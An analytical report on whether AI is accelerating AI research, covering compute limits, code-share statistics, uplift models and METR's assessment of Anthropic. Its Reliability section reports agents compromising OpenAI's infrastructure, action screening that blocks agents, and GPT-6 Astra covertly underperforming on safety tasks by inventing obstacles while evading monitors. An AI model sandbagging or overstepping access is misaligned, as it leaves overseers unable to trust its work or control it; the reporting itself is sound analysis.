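If each experiment uses a thousandth of the compute of a final run, a company can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size test. But the results may not carry over to large models. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gains from the algorithmic changes it tested at less than 10-fold in small training runs. The total rises to about 3,360-fold when those gains are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and one further innovation is added from other studies. Changes that help more in larger runs make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

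An idea that helps large models more than small ones may look unremarkable in a small test. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large models better, so a company that tested only small models would reject them. Limited computing power would then make it harder to discover improvements as well as to benefit from them.

Small experiments have already led researchers to a wrong conclusion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a widely cited rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It favored larger models too strongly, partly because the models in their experiments were small. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that companies should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge for larger models. The revised paper estimates that by 2023 the better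 rule had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming that companies had been following the old one.

On the other hand, the paper's evidence comes from small experiments too. Its largest models had only about 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers found the transformer's growing advantage by training models of several sizes and comparing how quickly each design improved. They also found that the post-2017 changes to transformers they tested helped models of different sizes about equally. A company could probably test many such changes on small models and save its large experiments for the few that seemed to depend on scale. However, this is easier in hindsight, and the 3,360-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation.

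Testing ideas separately can also mislead. Multiplying the individual gains from the changes tested in the paper predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Companies therefore need to test promising ideas in combination, which takes more experiments.

### Getting more from the same chips

Automated researchers might learn to predict the behavior of large models from smaller experiments than people need. If runs a tenth of the size gave the same information, they could test ten times as many ideas on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain of this kind speeds up research but doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change those conditions, the predictions would have to keep getting better as AI improved.

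Choosing experiments better could also save compute. If one idea in 20 works and AI can raise this to one in five, a company will find four times as many improvements with the same number of tests. The maximum gain is 20-fold, if every idea it tests works. AI's judgment seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

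Naam pointed out that OpenAI's researchers were using 124 times as many tokens as before but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is roughly what one would expect if compute were limiting the number of experiments. But the number of experiments doesn't measure whether agents helped researchers choose better ones.

Agents can also reduce waste. Denain and Wu note that experiments lose computing time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An agent that watches the runs and fixes them promptly gets more experiments out of the same hardware, so in this case labor does replace compute. The gain is limited, because if chips already do useful work half the time, eliminating all the waste can only double their output.

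More efficient inference, meaning that running a trained model takes less computing power, would free some of the chips used by AI systems that do research. If these systems used half of a company's research chips, cutting their use to zero would double the number left for experiments. Some experiments would also need less computing power. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computing time goes to generating a model's attempts at a task.

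The most important reply is that better algorithms can make experiments more efficient. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson point out that this has happened in the past. Suppose doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments. Both inputs to the formula double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and an *r* above 1 is again enough for acceleration.

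Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips only if experiments on models no more capable than before are still useful. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the current best, the models they experiment on must improve as the best models do. Each experiment then uses as much compute as before, and the company can't run any more of them. This is why the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis with full-size experiments is so pessimistic. Much of the disagreement about compute is over whether the smallest useful experiment grows along with the best models.

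Recent progress offers some support for the optimists. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who says a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. But companies may have found these efficiencies by running experiments on a growing supply of chips, and might have found them more slowly with a fixed supply.

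The supply of computing power is still growing, partly because revenue from better models helps pay for it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Growth at this rate would relieve the bottleneck considerably, but it may not last. Epoch AI notes that the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

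### The comparison with mathematics

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 without a comparable need for experiments. OpenAI's agents used a great deal of compute on the Navier–Stokes problem, but for reasoning rather than for training models to test each idea. Claude and Anthropic's mathematicians later proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They released about 17 million lines of code that let a computer check the proof, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report.

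In mathematics, where a failed idea wastes only the thinking that went into it, experimental compute has a weight close to zero in the formula for research effort. Multiplying labor by a hundred therefore multiplies research effort by nearly a hundred, although crowding may still reduce the results.

OpenAI's chief scientist thinks something similar could happen in AI research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances could conceivably reach pretraining as soon as 2027. Using data that accompanies the post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

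Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that a program can quickly check the results, such as whether new training code gives the right answers and runs faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help more with work of this kind, such as reducing the computing power needed to run models, than with new network designs, which take a lot of computing power to test. Mathematical ability might also reduce the number of these larger tests, because an AI that developed a good theory of how neural networks learn could rule out many ideas without training anything.

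Such a theory would have to be much more reliable than the rules researchers use now. A successful small training run, unlike a computer-checked proof, is only evidence about what a large one would do, and Kaplan's rule shows that even careful researchers can misread that evidence. Huxiu reports that after the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, listed experiments among AI's remaining gaps, along with specialist know-how and the pipelines that connect AI to practical work.

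Pretraining is a particularly hard place to substitute labor for compute, because its full-size experiments are among the most expensive in AI. If AI produced many fundamental advances in pretraining while experimental compute grew slowly, that would be strong evidence that labor can replace compute. Speedups to training code would be much weaker evidence, since researchers can test most of them on a few chips.

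## How much of AI research AI now does

Chips become the main limit on research only once labor is plentiful. By late 2026, AI supplied a great deal of labor for some parts of AI research and very little for others.

The broadest estimate comes from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story about the post, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

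Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using a scale from Epoch AI. If the models overrate Claude's part, 26% is too high, although overrating alone would hardly explain such a steep rise. The figure also depends on how one counts tasks. In a project with fifty bug fixes and one decision about what to study, an AI that did only the bug fixes would have led 98% of the tasks without choosing the project's direction.

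### Code

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's securities filing, reports a share of over 90% for September.

The May figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, excluding scripts and experimental code. The lines not traced to Claude include files that other software generated, so people typed less than 20% of the production code. The filing refers to contributions to the codebase and may count them differently, so the rise from May to September could partly reflect a change of method.

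OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put AI's share of the company's code at 80%. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that this could mean AI writes 80% of the lines, or that it has some part in 80% of the coding, including work that people then revise. Brockman's remark that it is hard to know what share AI doesn't write fits the second meaning better. Neither would show that research is faster. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but it reported no significant speed-up in its progress.

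AI is writing better code as well as more of it. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A separate Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only if the user didn't have to correct anything. Many staff members think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models, though the companies used different tasks and judges.

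### Debugging and infrastructure

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped build itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes the company's account. OpenAI said its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the new model's training run. Codex tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behavior differed from that of earlier models. The team also used early versions of the model to improve later versions' training. OpenAI didn't say how much time any of this saved.

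OpenAI's September report offers more evidence. It sorts the output of the company's agents using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Over the same months, researchers posted fewer and fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over these requests. The decline in requests is better evidence than the amount of text the agents produced, because it suggests that researchers needed less help from other people.

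The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. These figures measure usage, and a researcher can spend $600 on an agent that accomplishes nothing.

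Agents also take on repairs that people had put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes made its system more reliable without saving four years of an engineer's time.

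### Experiments

AI agents can now do most of the work of an experiment that someone else has specified. CORE-Bench tests one part of this work by giving a model the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

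OpenAI says that by September it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to steer many of the longer tasks. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but this figure measures running time, and eight hours of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than eight hours of a person's.

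### Ideas and directions

The evidence that AI can choose good next steps in research is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made a better decision than the researcher 64% of the time, but it tested this on 129 moments in real work sessions, all chosen because the researcher had gone off course. Anthropic gave each model the session up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's.

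When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two results imply that a model would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were like those in the first test. The test is more useful for comparing models. On the first test's 129 moments, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 had scored 51%.

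These are small decisions within a project, such as what to check after a training run crashes. People still mostly choose the project, and at OpenAI they still set the company's research priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents in August, but that share is a poor measure of how important the agents' plans are, since one sentence can redirect a month of work.

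Choosing which ideas to pursue may now be harder than coming up with them. Anthropic's staff, working with Claude, now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can follow up. Anthropic considers people still better than AI at judgments such as which of these deserve computing power.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgment, because breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart and most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This reasonably describes the day-to-day work, but choosing what to scale still takes judgment, because researchers would find problems to fix even if they had scaled up the wrong thing.

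### From more code to more research

Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, they contributed over 45 times as much, according to the securities filing. The headline of a Brazilian news article, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), presents this as a 45-fold increase in productivity. Anthropic says that even the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

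In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what 8 times as much code would imply if each new line were worth as much as an old one. Kwa's model divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else, such as planning and interpreting results, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version,

$$U = M^{\theta}$$

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the factor by which code output has grown, and θ is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets θ at 0.5, about the middle of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

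The simple version assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work is exactly 1. For other values, with *s* for the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, the model becomes

$$U = \left(\theta s^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \theta\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = s^{\sigma}U^{1-\sigma}$$

If σ is below 1, researchers use the time they save on coding for other work, so they write 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding much more than 8 times as fast. If σ is above 1, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel for an 8-fold rise, but not for the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reported later.

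| Elasticity, σ | Coding speedup, 8 times the code | Uplift, 8 times the code | Coding speedup, 45 times the code | Uplift, 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold | 550-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 45-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 23-fold | 12-fold |

At σ = 0 the model reduces to Amdahl's law, and code output could at most double, so an 8-fold rise rules that case out. The newer figure is much harder to interpret because it could mean an uplift of about 4 or about 12, depending on σ. The lowest estimate requires AI to speed up coding 550-fold, which is implausible.

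This assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, which it probably isn't, because AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8-fold rise by Kwa's central estimate of 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which implies an uplift of 2.1.

Researchers also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Some of Anthropic's new code also goes into products it sells, which may not help its research.

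Kwa still thinks the uplift at Anthropic is probably more than 2, and that about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush suggested corrections for wordy or low-value code that would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, for an uplift of 1.6. Anthropic could settle much of this by having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing what was left.

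A labor uplift of 2.8 would make Anthropic's AI progress about 1.8 times as fast, according to a rule of thumb that Kwa borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Under this rule, the pace of progress rises with labor uplift to the power of 0.55. Progress speeds up by less than the labor uplift because research also needs computing power.

### Trials and surveys

A randomized trial can measure the time AI saves without putting a value on each line of code. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

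METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models no longer slowed developers down and appeared to speed them up substantially. The true gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many also ran several agents at once, which made time per task a poor measure of output. A developer who does four one-hour tasks in parallel finishes all four in an hour, but each task still takes an hour. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

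The trial's other result, that people misjudge how much AI helps them, still matters because most of the newer evidence comes from surveys. In 2025, Anthropic found that its staff used Claude in 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

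In its poll, Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. But respondents still had to imagine doing their current work without AI, and some hadn't worked without it for a year. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed a smaller staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

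Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, because an uplift that large should already have had a big effect on progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. The post's guess is 5-fold, and the rule that Kwa uses gives 3.5-fold. This large disagreement over the uplift needed to double the pace matters more than whether the actual uplift is 2-fold or 4-fold.

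In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If the lower estimates of the uplift needed to double research speed are right, Anthropic's account implies that its actual uplift was probably still below about 3.5 to 5.

### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

In two systems, AI repeatedly proposes and tests improvements without a person approving each attempt. The first, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, improves programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer marks the parts of a working program that the system may change. In each round, AlphaEvolve shows some of the best earlier versions to Google's Gemini models, which propose further edits.

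Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small routine that multiplies matrices on its AI chips during Gemini's training. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the program has to cut them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. The system evolved a rule for choosing the tiles using half of the shapes that came up in practice, and engineers tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

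AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and the new rule leaves less of that capacity unused. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, which made it easier to debug and to trust in production.

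AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and sped up Gemini's training, so the two form a feedback loop, though a weak one. Cutting training time by 1% amounts to about one-seventieth of a doubling in algorithmic efficiency, and the researchers called the gains moderate and said each cycle takes months. The larger benefit may have been saved labor, because tuning a kernel took days of automated search instead of months of engineering.

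Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is much simpler. A coding agent gets one file containing the design and training code of a small language model, and instructions that a person has written in plain English. It changes the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single chip and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. It can try about 12 changes an hour, or 100 overnight.

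Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on nanochat, his small training project, which he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Some corrected his oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse. All the improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

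That is about a sixth of a doubling in efficiency from two days of unattended work, a much larger gain than AlphaEvolve's 1%. But Google's training system costs vastly more to run, so its engineers had probably left far fewer improvements to find. Five-minute runs also favor changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, and they can't reveal changes that help only at large scale. The agent improved nanochat but not itself, so its work did not create a feedback loop.

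In both cases, automation was possible because people had chosen a trustworthy score that was quick to compute. Gemini's engineers could time a kernel, and Karpathy could measure prediction error in five minutes.

### Reliability

More AI labor doesn't help much if the agents cause damage or do the work badly. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

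In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, and it screens every action before an agent carries it out. According to KSL, the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Such screening can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but it is much less likely to catch an agent that quietly does poor research.

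In November, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra was covertly underperforming on safety research, as described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

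The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research involves tasks that look unpleasant, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Researchers who get a refusal can do the task some other way, but if they get a poor result, they may conclude that the idea doesn't work.

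OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause. The comparison doesn't show that Astra held back on capabilities research, so AI may now be speeding up that work more than the safety research meant to keep pace with it. Anyone measuring AI's contribution in agent workdays or lines of code would have counted the weaker work in full.

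## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much AI has caused

Agent workdays and lines of code measure what goes into AI research. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers have to look at the results, comparing how quickly models improved in two periods. Even a clear speed-up could have causes other than AI, such as a company buying chips faster, hiring more people or training one unusually large model.

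Revenue growth can speed up for the whole industry even when it doesn't for any one company. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

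### How to tell AI's effect from other causes

The possible causes of a speed-up would leave different traces in a company's records.

| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Training compute grows faster than before, while algorithmic efficiency improves at its old pace |
| More experimental compute | Researchers run more tests, and progress slows if the extra chips go elsewhere |
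| Hiring | The speed-up follows growth in staff, even on teams that make little use of AI |
| A one-time jump | Scores leap with one model and then rise at the old rate |
| AI's help with research | Work that AI is good at speeds up most, and each better model adds more |

The last row requires evidence that AI's work contributes to the next model, not only that researchers are busy, because AI speeds up its own development only if that happens. Claude's 800 repairs at Anthropic count only to the extent that they made later models better or quicker to build. The time between models also matters. If each new model adds 10% to the pace of research, a company that finishes a model every six months gains 21% in a year, and one that finishes a model every three months gains 46%. Research also gets harder, which offsets some of this gain.

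Speed alone is a poor guide to how strong the feedback loop is. A company with excellent researchers and plenty of chips could progress very fast even if its loop is weak. A strong loop might also be hard to notice at first because its early gains are small.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on both questions comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent those eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

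METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That is a broader claim than METR's, since much valuable work has neither the clear instructions nor the gradable result that make a task well-specified.

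Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied the analysis, for example by changing its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. These versions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

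The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the acceleration.

Such estimates can depend heavily on the choice of dates. In Epoch AI's scores for public models, the best score rose by 10.9 points a year between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and GPT-5 Pro that October, then by 20.2 points a year until GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. But if the dividing line is GPT-5, which came out two months before GPT-5 Pro, the rates are 15.2 before and 14.9 after, so there is no acceleration. METR's estimate is more robust than these simple slopes because it uses more models over a longer period. Results also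 depend on which models are included, so Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways when it tests for acceleration. One version keeps only models that beat every earlier one, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from three companies.

METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The internal models that came after Claude Mythos stayed on the steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Without them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most of Anthropic's staff got access to it. This date is better for studying the feedback loop, since a model can start helping to build its successor long before any customer sees it.

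The benchmarks are becoming less useful. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of them, so further improvements may barely change the results.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration that remains. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only about 0.24. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

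The interviews are evidence that AI has had an effect, but they give little indication of its size. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right about the cause, the acceleration comes mainly from people working faster with AI.

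Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

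METR's reasons for the 80% are in the redacted part, so readers who trust its judgment can treat the figure as an informed guess. The only other support available to readers is some interview remarks and the fact that training compute was ruled out as an explanation. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

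### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when two conditions hold. First, it must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly due to the automation of AI research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

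Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 put the company's speed-up from AI below the threshold factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

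The numerical difference is small but matters a lot, because the policy sets a threshold at 2 and the estimate was far too imprecise to show which side the company was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk "low" with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR had objected that the argument in the previous report, from February, overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

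In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. The company said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, an expectation is enough, so the announcement doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace.

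Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already passed the policy's threshold. That view is reasonable, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, comparing the past year with its fastest earlier period would give a factor below 1.9.

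### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The inference has three steps, each with an assumption that could be wrong.

Of the two parts of effective compute, researchers directly improve only algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. When algorithms used to account for a fraction *w* of progress, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to go faster by a factor of

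$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{w}$$

*k* is 3 when *w* is one-half and 2.5 when *w* is two-thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that AECI tracks effective compute, so that twice as many points a year means twice as many doublings.

Research takes experimental compute as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so research effort is the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labor has to rise by a factor of *k* squared, an uplift of 4 to 9. This range depends heavily on the weights. The uplift would be *k* cubed, or 8 to 27, if compute had a weight of two-thirds, and about 3.5 to 7.4 if labor had a weight of 0.55, as in the rule from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa used.

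Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and chip purchases had been growing just quickly enough to maintain the old pace, so they can't maintain a higher one. AI has to make up the difference, which grows every month. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift has risen from 4–9 to perhaps 10, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

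The growth equation shows how fast the gap widens. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, that returns to research (*r*) are 1 and that there is no crowding among researchers. After *t* years at the faster pace, the uplift has to be

$$U = \left(k \times 3^{(k-1)t}\right)^2$$

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if algorithmic progress is 2 times as fast | Uplift needed if it is 3 times as fast |
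|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 3 months | 7-fold | 27-fold |
| 6 months | 12-fold | 81-fold |
| 12 months | 36-fold | 729-fold |

Cotra's tenfold uplift corresponds to about five months in the middle column. The figures in the lower right of the table are far too high, since nobody reports an uplift anywhere near 729, yet Anthropic's scores had been rising at the faster rate for about a year when METR finished. This mismatch arises partly because AI was probably not the main cause of the speedup at first. The returns to research may also be higher than 1; if *r* is 2, each figure in the table takes twice as long to reach. The remaining possibility is that something other than AI labor kept growing faster than before.

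In Cotra's favor, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12 in October with the company's best internal model. But this figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR called it very loose evidence. It is also three times the median answer from March. Cotra's definition is demanding, too. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues.

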